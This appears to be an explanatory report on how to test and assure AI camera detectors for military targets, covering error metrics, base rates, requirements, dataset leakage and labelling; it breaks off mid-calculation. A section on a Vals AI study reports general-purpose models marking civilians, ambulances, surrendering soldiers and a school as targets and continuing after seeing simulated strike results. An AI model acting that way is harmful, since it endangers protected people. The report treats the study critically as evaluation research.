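# Assurance of AI-based target detection: how to show that a battlefield camera system reports only valid detections

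## How a camera-fed detector works and what assurance adds

AI-based target detection uses a machine-learning model to find military objects, such as armoured vehicles, in pictures from a camera, which may be mounted on a drone, a vehicle or a mast. The model, or detector, runs on a computer close to the camera, and the system sends short reports of what it has found to people or machines elsewhere. Assurance means showing, with evidence, that such a system is good enough for a stated use. For a detector, this mostly means showing that its reports are valid. A report is valid if the object exists, belongs to the stated class, and was at the reported place at the reported time.

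### From camera to report

Detection starts with a frame, a single still from the video, which software often cleans up before analysis. InternetUA's *Новий штучний інтелект для дронів відстежує до 16 цілей без допомоги оператора* (2026) describes Prism A-ISR, an onboard system from the American company Teledyne FLIR that first removes noise and haze, stabilises the picture and raises its resolution. The maker says it works in cycles of about 10 milliseconds. The detector therefore receives a processed picture, which can differ considerably from what a person would see on a screen. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on military target recognition, gives the example of a machine that receives 14-bit pixels at 120 frames per second while the human viewer gets 8-bit video at 30.

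The detector takes a frame as input, in the form of a grid of numbers, and computes a list of detections. Each detection has a box around part of the image, a class such as "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score ranks detections against one another, but it takes a separate test to establish whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right.

Many detectors produce several overlapping boxes for one vehicle, so the next step removes duplicates. The usual method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats with the highest-scoring box left. When two tanks are parked side by side, their boxes can overlap, and the method may delete the correct box for one of them. Some newer designs learn to give one box per object and skip this step.

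The system then drops every detection with a score below the sending threshold and passes the rest to a tracker. The tracker links detections across frames by predicting where each object should appear next and looking for a box near that spot. A tank that stays in view for ten seconds at 30 frames per second appears in 300 frames, but the recipient wants one report about it. Mistakes also repeat across frames. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that a single rock can produce 30 false alarms per second. Testers have to decide beforehand whether to count those as one error or many.

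The last step is the report, which normally gives at least the object's position in the image, the matching latitude and longitude, the class and a probability estimate. To convert a pixel to a point on the map, the software also needs the camera's position and pointing angle, the time, and a laser range or a model of the terrain. An error in any of these can put a correctly recognised tank in the wrong field, so even a flawless detector can lead to a false report. Standard report formats include Cursor-on-Target, from the American research organisation MITRE, which carries the "what", "when" and "where" of an object. The *SAPIENT Interface Control Document*, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), has a separate message type for detection reports. SAPIENT is Dstl's architecture for networked sensors.

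### Why the images stay behind

Sending a detection report takes far less radio capacity than sending the video. A thermal camera of 640 by 512 pixels, running at 14 bits per pixel and 120 frames per second, produces about 550 megabits per second before compression. A 500-byte report is 4,000 bits. Compressed video is much smaller than raw video but still far larger than a text message, and radio capacity near the front is scarce. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* describes settings where network access is "denied, degraded, intermittent, or limited" and where enemies can jam or exploit the remaining links.

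Engineers have also worked to make the reports themselves smaller. sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026) reports that changing SAPIENT's message format from text-based XML to a binary encoding cut the bandwidth a network needs by about 60%. Dstl (2026) has since announced a companion standard for targeting, Assured Intent Messaging, which keeps messages small so that they are more likely to get through a poor network.

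Operators' time is also limited. The British guidance page *SAPIENT autonomous sensor system* (2024) gives operator workload, along with bandwidth, as a reason for local processing, because most security systems send raw data to a person who must watch and interpret all of it. SPIE's *Improved aerial surveillance using onboard image processing*, on the small drones that coalition forces flew in Iraq and Afghanistan, notes that sharper cameras would have both overloaded the radio link and produced images that took analysts considerably longer to search.

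An enemy can also find a system's position by locating the source of its transmissions. An industry representative in the trade article *Artificial Intelligence* argues that a covert system which processes data on board and transmits only in limited bursts is less likely to be detected. The representative has a commercial interest in this claim, but the reasoning is sound, because shorter transmissions give a direction finder less signal to locate.

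The recipient of a text report may never see the frame behind it or the object's surroundings, which might have shown that the "tank" was a wreck in a scrapyard. Some systems reduce this problem by sending a small crop of the image with the text, but they send nothing from the frames they discard. When the detector misses a vehicle, no message goes out, so nobody downstream knows that there was something to miss. A headquarters that checked every report it received could work out what share were false, but not how many vehicles the system had missed. That number can only come from trials in which somebody independently recorded what was there, or from stored video that somebody recovers and searches afterwards.

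### Counting right and wrong

Testers score a detector against ground truth, the record of what was really in the scene. A detection that matches a real target of the same class is a true positive. A detection that matches no target is a false positive, or false alarm. A real target without a matching detection is a miss, or false negative. Two ratios summarise the counts:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

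recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + misses)

Suppose a set of test images contains 10 armoured vehicles and the detector produces 12 detections. Eight match a vehicle, four fall on rocks and sheds, and two vehicles are missed. Precision is 8/12, or 67%, and recall is 8/10, or 80%. In the older military literature, *Definitions and Performance Measures* calls recall the "probability of detection" and precision the reliability of a detection report.

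Neither precision nor recall means much alone. A program that declared a target at every pixel would have 100% recall, and precision would be perfect if a program marked only the most obvious tank in the whole test set. Increasing the sending threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall. A claim that a detector is "99% accurate" is also of little use to a buyer, because accuracy depends on the number of true negatives, and there is no natural way to count the places in an image where a target is absent.

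The word "match" hides a decision as well. The usual rule relies on intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted box and the true box overlap, divided by the area that the two cover together. Say that the true box around one of the eight vehicles is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and that the detector's box is the same size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right:

overlap = 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels

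combined area = 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 pixels

intersection over union = 4,000 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 0.67

With a required overlap of 0.5, a common choice, this is a match. With a stricter 0.75 it is not, so the box counts as a false positive and the vehicle as a miss. If the other seven matches hold, precision falls from 67% to 58% and recall from 80% to 70%, even though the detector has produced the same boxes. A precision figure is therefore incomplete without its matching rule. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of US Air Force testing, rightly calls intersection over union "more of a parameter than a metric".

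The right rule for counting a detection as valid depends on how the detection will be used. A box that straddles two adjacent vehicles may be useful if the system only has to draw an operator's eye to a patch of ground. If the system reports coordinates, the error in the target's position on the ground matters more than the box's overlap with the target in the image.

### From prescreener to learned detector

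The problem is much older than the current technology. Early radar operators learned to tell different kinds of targets apart by listening to the returned signal. The attempt to automate this work, with radar and later with cameras, is called automatic target recognition.

The traditional design has two stages. A prescreener searches the image for anything that stands out from the background, such as a hot patch in a thermal picture, and passes on a ranked list of candidates. A classifier then rejects the clutter and assigns a class to what is left, for example by comparing each candidate with stored templates of known vehicles. A longer list can include more of the targets, but the classifier can only process a limited number of candidates per frame. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives an illustration in which one prescreener needs a list of 8 to catch 95% of the targets and another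 needs 64. Testers can measure the two stages separately, so when the system misses a tank they can find out which stage missed it.

With deep learning, which took off around 2012, detectors learn what a tank looks like from examples instead of from a description written by engineers. Engineers show a neural network many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, until the boxes it produces match the labels. Some of these detectors still propose regions first and then classify them, but they learn both steps from examples.

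Project Maven brought such detectors into American military use at scale. The US Department of Defense set it up in April 2017, first to speed up the analysis of drone video, and its staff adapted commercial computer-vision software to do this. According to the National Academies, the team had to borrow its testing practices from industry and universities, because the department had no established method for testing AI and each of its research laboratories had built procedures for its own projects.

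### Working and assured

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it serves its purpose in real use. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) notes that machine-learning developers use "validation" differently, to mean the development team's repeated scoring of a model during training in order to tune the training. A detector that its supplier calls "validated" may therefore have had only this scoring, with no check that it serves its purpose in real use.

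Assurance covers both kinds of checking and whether their combined evidence is sufficient. Ashmore and colleagues describe it as generating evidence that a machine-learning component is sufficiently safe for its intended use. They look for that evidence at every stage: data collection, training, verification of the trained model, and deployment in a larger system. Verification needs images that are independent of the training set because it tests how the model performs on new inputs. If the error on those images is too high, the developers go back to the data or the training. The results eventually become part of an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is fit for a stated use in a stated setting.

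Some of the evidence for conventional software comes from reading its code, because an inspector can work out from the hand-written rules how it will handle an untested input. A learned detector has no such rules, and an inspector cannot tell from its weights whether it will mistake a combine harvester for a tank.

Mathematical proof can partly fill the gap. Ashmore and colleagues count formal verification among the available methods, and it can establish properties that can be stated exactly, for instance that tiny changes to the pixels of a given image will not change the result. But nobody can prove that a detector finds tanks, because nobody has an exact definition of a tank in pixels.

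The assurance case rests largely on sampled behaviour. Testers run the detector on many examples, count the errors, and argue that the examples resemble the intended use. The case depends mostly on that last argument. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes a measured detection probability as "only a measure of performance in a controlled experiment". Such a measurement predicts future performance only as far as the future data resemble the test data.

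A successful demonstration supplies very little of this. *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, 2026) describes an exercise in Kenya in which two ground robots from ARX Robotics worked with British soldiers. According to the company, its system identified targets, passed them into the army's AI-enabled targeting network, and made the process from sensing to action ten times faster. This means that the equipment ran in the field and that the network accepted its messages, which many projects fail to achieve. But neither the connection nor the speed shows how often the system was wrong. Judging its reports would require knowing how many targets were in view, how many the system missed, how many reports were false, what the conditions were, and whether anyone had tuned the software on similar ground beforehand. The speed makes these questions more pressing because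 people further down the chain have less time to notice a mistake.

The brigade's commander also described the equipment as "proven on the battlefield in Ukraine". Combat use is good evidence that a machine survives rough handling and that soldiers find it useful. It yields error rates only if someone recorded the errors, and missed targets are especially hard to count in combat.

The National Academies describe a case from Project Maven in 2019 and 2020 in which extra testing kept a detector update with operationally unacceptable performance out of service. Vendors supplied their own test results, but the Maven team insisted on further tests with images the vendors had never seen. In these tests, one update to a detector already in service scored worse than the version it was meant to replace. Every earlier update had brought an improvement, and the test itself might have been at fault,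 so the team repeated it with more data. The result was the same, and the team held the update back even though users needed it immediately. It later emerged that the vendor had lost several key data scientists, and that their replacements, who knew the model less well, had delivered the update without enough testing. The vendor's own testing had not kept the update from being delivered, and a short demonstration on a few clear targets might not have exposed the problem either.

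However, nobody had set formal performance requirements for Maven's models, so acceptance depended mainly on the team and the users agreeing that a model had done well enough under operational conditions. The team could show that the new version was worse than the old one, but it had no formal requirement for judging whether the old one was good enough.

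## What counts as a valid report and how the requirement is set

Project Maven's testers had no formal requirement to test against. To write one, a buyer first has to decide what each report will mean. "Armoured vehicle at this position" and "enemy target at this position" may refer to the same bounding box, but calling the vehicle an enemy requires evidence that the image may not contain.

### What an image can settle

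A report can be invalid in five ways. The reported object may not exist, because the detector reacted to a shadow or a warm rock. The object may exist but belong to another class. The class may be right but the position or time wrong. The report may describe a vehicle correctly, but the vehicle may belong to a friendly army. Or the vehicle may belong to the enemy but be one that the law forbids soldiers to attack, such as a military ambulance.

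The definition of a valid report covers existence, class, position and time. It leaves out hostility and lawfulness, mainly because a camera rarely supplies enough information to establish them.

| Layer | What the image can contribute | Other information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Usually enough, if the object is large and clear | More frames or a second sensor in poor conditions |
| Class | Often enough, if little of the object is hidden | A closer view, knowledge of local vehicles |
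| Position and time | The object's place in the frame | Camera position and angle, a clock, a range or terrain model |
| Hostility | Markings, sometimes | Positions of friendly units, intelligence, earlier movements |
| Lawfulness | Some signs of protection, such as a red cross or raised hands | The object's use, who is nearby, the expected harm, a commander's judgement |

A requirement should limit both the position error and the delay of a report. If a report takes 30 seconds to arrive, a vehicle driving at 40 km/h may be about 330 metres away by then. The report is still valid, because the vehicle was there at the stated time, but it will mislead anyone who reads it as current. Each report should therefore carry the time the frame was captured, which may be well before the time the report was sent.

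It is harder to establish that a vehicle is hostile than to identify its type. Russia and Ukraine both use tanks of Soviet design, and each has captured vehicles from the other. A detector can learn the shape of a T-72, but the shape is the same whichever side is driving it. Painted markings help when they are visible, though crews can cover or copy them. Suppose that 95% of a detector's "armoured vehicle" reports are right and that 90% of armoured vehicles in the sector are hostile. Then only about 86% of the reports concern a hostile armoured vehicle, and perfect recognition of the class would raise this only to 90%.

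### Distinction in the law of war

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which most states have joined but the United States has not, defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A camera can often record an object's nature and location, but the object's use may become clear only after hours of watching, and its purpose, meaning its intended future use, may not be visible at all.

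A soldier can also become protected from one minute to the next, because soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are no longer lawful targets. A detector could learn to recognise some visible signs of this, such as raised hands. But somebody lying still in a field may be wounded, dead, asleep or aiming a rifle, and these can look much the same from a drone overhead. A soldier may also surrender after the camera has taken the frame.

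Vehicles raise similar problems. Armies and civilians drive the same pickup trucks, old army lorries end up on farms, and some armies build ambulances on the hulls of armoured personnel carriers. A detector that labels such an ambulance "armoured personnel carrier" has recognised the hull correctly, but the report's validity depends on whether the requirement gives armoured ambulances their own class.

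Sometimes whether a target is valid depends on information in a file rather than in the image. In February 2026 an American missile struck a primary school next to a military complex in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, describes the two main failures that investigators found, neither of which a better image detector would have fixed: the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note that the building was a school, and its systems did not exchange information.

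Software can combine such information. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes how engineers from Palantir, a data company with a large role in Maven, demonstrated software that analyses several data sources to check whether civilians are in or beside a building proposed as a target. This could help assess lawfulness, but each added source brings its own errors, which tests of the camera detector do not cover.

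Several legal commentators object to treating a model's output as an answer to the legal question. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that machine-learning outputs are probabilistic, so some margin of error always remains. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns against replacing the law's "qualitative judgments" with statistical inference. The Protocol sets no acceptable error rate and requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. These objections are strong against a system that reports "lawful target, 0.93", but weaker against one that reports "tracked armoured vehicle, 0.93" and leaves the remaining layers to people, provided those people have the time and information they need.

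### The Vals AI study

In November 2026 the American evaluation company Vals AI published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, which describes an experiment where these layers diverged. The experiment covered 14 general-purpose AI models in three settings. Such models handle text and images for many kinds of tasks, whereas a battlefield detector does one job. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the models would take part in target-finding, and the results should be read with that in mind.

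For the drone test, the researchers built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They saved frames from almost 200 camera positions to imitate the views from attack, bomber and observation drones. They then used a neural network to add terrain detail, signal noise and on-screen symbols (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов. Достаточно назвать войну игрой*). Each model had to draw boxes around all visible military targets, but the models often also boxed civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers.

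Precision and recall cannot be calculated from the share of responses that contain at least one marked target. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) gives this share as 71% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Antipov points out that it counts any marked target, including a correctly marked tank. A model whose boxes were all correct could therefore score 100%, and a model that declined the task would score zero. NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026) likewise notes that a similar figure from the satellite test measures readiness to name a target, not how often a model chose civilian ones.

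In the survey test, models only had to report whether a person was visible below an observation drone. A positive report led to a simulated strike, after which the model received a picture of the aftermath. Most models continued to report people after seeing these pictures. Antipov describes a sequence in which Claude Opus 5.5 stopped only after eight of its detections had led to strikes. Those hit included civilians, children, people in press or aid-organisation vests and a surrendering soldier. An ordinary test of person detection would have scored these reports as true positives because each correctly identified a person.

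The satellite test used real pictures of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025, before the strike. A fence had separated the school from the military complex for several years, and the more detailed pictures showed a playground with children. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 22 of 32 trials (69%), while the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 6%. Three OpenAI models never marked it when given the plain task, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). Because the pictures contained evidence that the building was a school, marking it was a failure of recognition as well as of legal judgement. However, 32 trials on one site cannot give an error rate for schools in general, and a model could score zero either by recognising the school or by marking nothing at all.

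The Vals AI study supports the narrow point that a model can find people reliably and still fail to separate those the law protects from those it does not. A buyer who orders a detector for the class "target" will get a product with the same problem. The class should be a physical description that two trained people would usually agree on from the picture, such as "tracked armoured vehicle". Vals AI did not set out to measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether their choices would be lawful, or how they would perform within the American military's own procedures. EconoTimes adds that delays and limited onboard computing made general-purpose models impractical for live targeting at the time. The study therefore provides no error rate for a dedicated detector.

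### Why a 1% false-positive rate can be far too high

Even when the target class is well defined, most reports can be false if real targets are rare. Suppose a camera passes over 10,000 objects during a mission, including cars, sheds and boulders, and 50 of them are armoured vehicles. The detector reports 90% of the armoured vehicles (its recall) and wrongly reports 1% of the other objects (its false-positive rate).

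true reports = 0.90 × 50 = 45

false reports = 0.01 × 9,950 ≈ 100

precision = 45 ÷ (45 + 100) ≈ 31%

More than two in three reports are false, although the detector is wrong about only one non-target in a hundred. There are 199 non-targets for every target, so false reports outnumber valid ones even though the detector detects most of the targets.

To reach a precision of 95% with the same recall, the 45 true reports can have only about 2.4 false ones beside them:

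permitted false reports = 45 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 2.4

false-positive rate = 2.4 ÷ 9,950 ≈ 0.024%

This is about 40 times lower than the original 1%. The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of objects that are targets. In the table, recall stays at 90% and the false-positive rate at 1%, and only the number of armoured vehicles changes.

| Armoured vehicles among 10,000 objects | True reports | False reports | Precision | False-positive rate needed for 95% precision |
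|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 100 | 4% | 0.0024% |
| 50 | 45 | 100 | 31% | 0.024% |
| 500 | 450 | 95 | 83% | 0.25% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | 4.7% |

The last row resembles a test set in which half of the objects are targets, which developers find convenient because it gives them many targets to score. A supplier could honestly measure 99% precision on such a set and still deliver a detector whose reports are mostly false in the field, where targets are rarer. Anyone reading a precision figure therefore needs to know how common targets were in the test.

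Overall accuracy hides the problem. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in assurance templates written for Dstl, note that a program looking for something that occurs in 1% of cases can be 99% accurate by always answering "no". In the 50-vehicle example, a program that never reported anything would be 99.5% accurate, compared with about 99.0% for the detector, which finds 45 of the vehicles.

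Real scenes come with no list of non-targets, so a false-positive rate in percent is awkward to put in a contract. A limit on the number of false reports per hour or per mission avoids this problem. If the mission in the example lasts four hours, a false-positive rate of 1% means 100 false reports, or 25 an hour. A precision of 95% would allow two or three in the whole mission. A limit per mission also works when there are no enemy vehicles in the area. Every report is then false, so even one makes precision zero, however good the detector is.

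### Writing the requirement

Bloomfield and colleagues want each requirement to be traceable back to a document that describes how the forces will use the equipment and forward to individual tests. They admit that testable requirements are hard to write for machine learning, because no test can guarantee that a detector will always meet them. They advise defining a threshold of acceptable performance as clearly as possible and demanding a full justification for any shortfall. The team that chooses the threshold needs people who understand the statistics and people who understand the operational risk.

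The figures are meaningful only within an operating envelope, the stated range of places, weather, light, distances, angles, sensors and targets for which they should hold. Almost any detector will reach 90% recall on tanks that appear large and clear at noon. According to the US Department of Defense's guidance on testing AI-enabled systems, testers also need to describe a system's performance envelope to cover a huge number of possible inputs, because they can then interpolate between the points they have tested. The guidance also warns that machine-learning systems often react chaotically to small changes in the input. Good results at 1 km and 3 km are therefore weaker evidence about performance at 2 km than they would be for most other equipment.

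The image the detector receives also depends on the camera and lens, not just on distance. A camera 640 pixels wide with a 10-degree field of view covers a strip about 350 metres across at a distance of 2 km. Each pixel spans roughly 55 centimetres, so a 7-metre tank seen from the side is about 13 pixels long. A lens with half that field of view would make it about 26 pixels long. An envelope that gives a maximum distance should also name the camera and lens, or state a minimum target size in pixels.

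The example requirement below is for a reconnaissance drone, and its numbers are invented. An "encounter" is one continuous appearance of one object in the camera's view, however many frames it lasts.

- **Envelope:** open farmland in daylight, without snow, fog or rain; the named camera and lens; 500 to 2,000 metres from the target; tracked armoured vehicles with at least half of the hull in view.
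- **Recall:** the system reports at least 90% of encounters with such vehicles, within 10 seconds of each vehicle coming into view.
- **False reports:** at most two per four-hour mission. A report counts as false if it places the vehicle more than 20 metres from its true position.
- **Delay:** each report reaches the recipient within 5 seconds of the frame it describes.
- **Grave confusions:** the system reports at most 1 in 1,000 encounters with ambulances, buses and other listed vehicles as an armoured vehicle.

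The 10-second limit exists because a detector could find nearly every tank but too late to be useful. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and recommends that programme offices, testers and operators keep revising the key metrics together. The supplier then has to work towards metrics that keep changing. A sensible compromise is to let the metrics change during development but fix them before the acceptance test, so that nobody can choose the measure after seeing the results.

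The required numbers also have to be achievable. If no supplier can get down to two false reports per mission, the buyer can narrow the envelope, accept lower recall to reduce false reports, or change how the forces use the system. A precision of 31% might be tolerable if each report includes a picture and an analyst has time to look at it, but not if reports go straight to an artillery unit. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limited early use as one way to gain confidence in a novel system. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends that test results inform both the system's developers and those who plan its use.

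### Separate limits for the gravest confusions

A single limit on false reports counts a boulder reported as an armoured vehicle the same as an ambulance reported as one. Suppose the 10,000 objects in the earlier example include 20 ambulances, and the detector reports two of them as armoured vehicles and makes no other false reports. With 45 true reports and two false ones, its precision is 96%. It therefore meets both a 95% precision requirement and the limit of two false reports per mission, even though it mistook one in ten ambulances for an armoured vehicle.

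The separate limit should therefore be a share of the protected objects the camera encounters. Where ambulances are rare, a detector could easily meet a per-mission limit even if it got most of them wrong. The drawback is that confirming a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes thousands of test encounters with ambulances.

Research on language models offers a precedent for separate measures. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) compared language models as decision-makers in a simulated conflict. One metric recorded how often they chose civilian targets, and another how often they chose dual-use targets, which serve both civilian and military purposes. Two more measured the models' mean and maximum tolerance for simulated civilian casualties. The setting is very different from that of a camera detector, but the same approach applies. Reporting the worst result alongside the average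 would reveal, for instance, a detector that does well on civilian vehicles on average but badly on one type of school bus.

Misses and partial errors also have different consequences. A missed tank may surprise the unit that relied on the system. If the detector reports a tank as a lorry, the strict count includes both a false report and a miss, but the recipient at least knows that a vehicle is there. Reporting a friendly tank as an armoured vehicle is valid under the definition, but it could lead to the worst outcome of the three. The wider system should limit that danger, which it can do by comparing the report with the known positions of friendly units.

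All of these limits depend on how the labels sort objects into classes. Bloomfield and colleagues regard the training data as the source of most, if not all, of the detailed functional requirements for a learned component. If the labellers put armoured ambulances in the same class as armoured personnel carriers, the detector will learn to do the same, even if the contract lists them separately.

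## Test images and their labels

To check a requirement such as "90% of encounters", testers need images that were not used to build the detector, and reliable labels for those images. Images of military vehicles are scarce, and the people who label them make mistakes. Both problems distort the measured error rates.

### Four datasets and who may see them

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, divides a project's data into four sets.

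| Dataset | Purpose | Content | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting the model's weights | Real images, synthetic images or both | Yes |
| Validation | Scoring the model during training and tuning its settings | Images from the same population as the training set | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model's abilities and limits | Possibly the same population again | Yes, they share it with the testers |
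| Independent test | Evaluating the model for operational use | No image in common with the other sets; both familiar and new conditions | No |

Under these definitions, a supplier's "test-set result" may come from images that its own engineers have had for months. Sharing the test set is useful during development because it lets developers and testers score a model in the same way. But a claim about performance on images the developers have never seen requires results from the independent set.

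A visible test set can mislead even when developers don't cheat. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 80%, and scores them all on the same 100 vehicles. Chance typically moves each score by about 4 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will score about 87%. The team will naturally deliver that version and report 87%, but its recall on new images will be about 80%. The effect is smaller in practice because real versions share many of their errors, but it grows as the team tries more versions.

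A withheld set also becomes less useful as it is reused. If the testers tell the developers which images the detector failed on, the developers can fix those failures and little else. Testers reveal less if they return only overall scores, and using a new set for each major evaluation is safer still. The Department of Defense wants the independent set to grow over time anyway, to cover more of the conditions in which forces will use the system.

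The independent set has to include unfamiliar examples because the detector will encounter them on the battlefield. New images from familiar conditions show whether the detector learned its task, while images with a new vehicle variant or an unfamiliar landscape show how far its performance drops when conditions change. Testers should report the two results separately, because anyone who chooses the mix of images can otherwise choose the overall figure. If recall is 95% in familiar conditions and 40% in unfamiliar ones, a set with 20% unfamiliar images gives an overall recall of 84%, and an even mix gives about 68%.

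A representative test set should cover the full range of conditions in the operating envelope, in the proportions in which they occur. These conditions include vehicle types and paint, sensors, background clutter, time of day and weather. Adding more images of the same kind will not correct a skewed selection. A million frames of tanks in summer fields would give a very precise estimate of recall in those fields, but not in other conditions. Testers often cannot know how common each condition will be, which is another reason to break the results down by condition.

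Public image collections rarely fit a particular military use well. In *Assuring trustworthy computer vision for rapid counter-drone system testing and deployment*, Anaudov, Chua and colleagues raise this problem for counter-drone systems and propose that forces build internal reference datasets, with a method for grading how hard each target is to detect. The paper comes from a company that sells AI testing, but grading difficulty is a good idea because otherwise a supplier can improve its score by testing on easier targets.

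### How leakage inflates results

Leakage happens when information about the test images gets into the training. It usually comes from the way somebody split the data. Suppose a developer has a five-minute drone video at 30 frames per second, 9,000 frames in all, and randomly assigns 80% of them to training and 20% to testing. The frames just before and after a given test frame each have an 80% chance of being in the training set:

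chance that neither neighbour is in training = 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

For 96% of the test frames, the detector has trained on an almost identical picture taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later, so it can score very well by memorising the scene. Near-identical frames also make a test look larger than it is.

Assigning whole videos to one side of the split removes this problem but leaves others. If the same tank appears in a training video and a test video, the detector may have learned that tank's paint and dents. If all of the videos come from one test range, it may have learned features of the range, such as the hardstandings where vehicles tend to park and the tracks they churn up. The same problem occurs in wildlife research. *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) cites a 2018 Caltech study of animal-detection software at 20 camera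 sites. The software did extremely well at the sites where it had been trained and poorly at new ones.

The test set should contain vehicles, sites and recording periods that are entirely absent from the training data. This is hard when a trial has only six vehicles and one range, and developers will want all six vehicles for training. A buyer should at least ask how the supplier split the data, because a score from a random split by frame gives almost no evidence of how the system will perform in new scenes.

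### The Binghamton landmine study

An experiment at Binghamton University in New York State shows how large the gap can be. Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin (2026) describe it in *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines*. They trained YOLO, a widely used type of detector, to find PFM-1 mines in ordinary colour photographs. The PFM-1 is a small plastic landmine that aircraft or artillery scatter over wide areas, and it is hard to find with a metal detector. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Detecting Plastic Butterfly Landmines from the Air*, the researchers used several drones and smartphones to take more than 5,800 pictures of an inert mine on different kinds of ground around the campus. They then collected separate pictures of the inert mine and 3D-printed copies at new places with new sensors.

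The team trained one model on the mine pictures alone and another on the mine pictures plus COCO, a large public collection of pictures of everyday objects. The table below shows the precision and recall that Rock-Torcivia reports, and the last two columns give the equivalent counts per 100 mines in view.

| Model | Test images | Precision | Recall | Mines found | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
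| Mines only | Familiar | 57% | 93% | 93 | 70 |
| Mines only | Separately collected | 74% | 24% | 24 | 8 |
| Mines and COCO | Familiar | 94% | 85% | 85 | 5 |
| Mines and COCO | Separately collected | 80% | 14% | 14 | 4 |

The second model looks nearly ready for use when tested on the familiar images, but it misses six of every seven mines in the new ones. Precision reflects little of this decline. The first model's precision even rises on the new images, because it marks far fewer objects in them.

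Even a recall of 14% may be useful for a first sweep that flags suspect areas, which is how Karwandyar and colleagues intend the method to be used, though it would be useless for clearing a footpath. Scattered mines rarely lie alone. If a field contains 20 mines and the detector has an independent 14% chance of finding each, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The true figure is probably lower, since tall grass that hides one mine will hide its neighbours too.

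The size of the drop does not carry over to tanks, which are much larger and come in more variants. The place, the sensor and sometimes the object also changed together, so the results cannot show which change caused the drop. The objects in the second test may not all have been new. Binghamton University (2026) describes the copies as part of the training, but the paper's abstract describes them as part of the second test. If the university's description is right, the second test was easier than it should have been.

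Still, drops of this kind are common. Thomas Pingel, one of the researchers, told Rock-Torcivia that scores of 80 or 90% are easy to get without separately collected test images, and that detectors then repeatedly fall short in use. The same happens in radiology, where 81% of the 86 deep-learning algorithms in one study were less accurate on external data. A buyer should expect some drop and ask the supplier to measure it.

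### Establishing what was really there

Testers know most reliably what is in a scene when they have placed the objects themselves. *An Accessible Seeded Field for Humanitarian Mine Action Research* (2023) describes a test field where researchers buried explosive remnants of war at chosen depths, so that anyone testing a sensor there can compare its results with the burial record. Testers can park armoured vehicles at surveyed points, or fit satellite-positioning trackers to those that move. Software then combines the tracker's log with the camera's position and angle to calculate where the vehicle should appear in each frame. The tracker and camera clocks have to agree, because a vehicle at 40 km/h covers 11 metres per second. A one-second offset would therefore cause an 11-metre error, more than half of the 20-metre position limit in the example requirement.

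A tracker cannot show whether a vehicle was visible to the camera. The example requirement covers only vehicles with at least half of the hull in view, so a vehicle hidden behind a barn does not count as a miss. Somebody therefore has to check the images too. But labellers who have only the images will overlook some well-camouflaged vehicles. If the detector also overlooks them, they are not counted as misses, and the measured recall is too high. The best record uses trackers to establish which vehicles were present and labellers to judge how much of each one the camera could see.

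Labellers disagree more than their overall percentage agreement suggests. Suppose two people independently examine 1,000 objects. Each marks 50 as armoured vehicles, but they agree on only 35 of these. They disagree about 30 objects, so their overall agreement is 97%. Almost all of that agreement comes from objects that are obviously not tanks, such as sheds and boulders. Of the 65 objects that at least one of them marked, they agree on 54%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement.

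The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many vehicles both people missed. The second labeller found 35 of the first one's 50 vehicles, or 70%. If that labeller finds 70% of all vehicles, the total is:

estimated vehicles = 50 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 71

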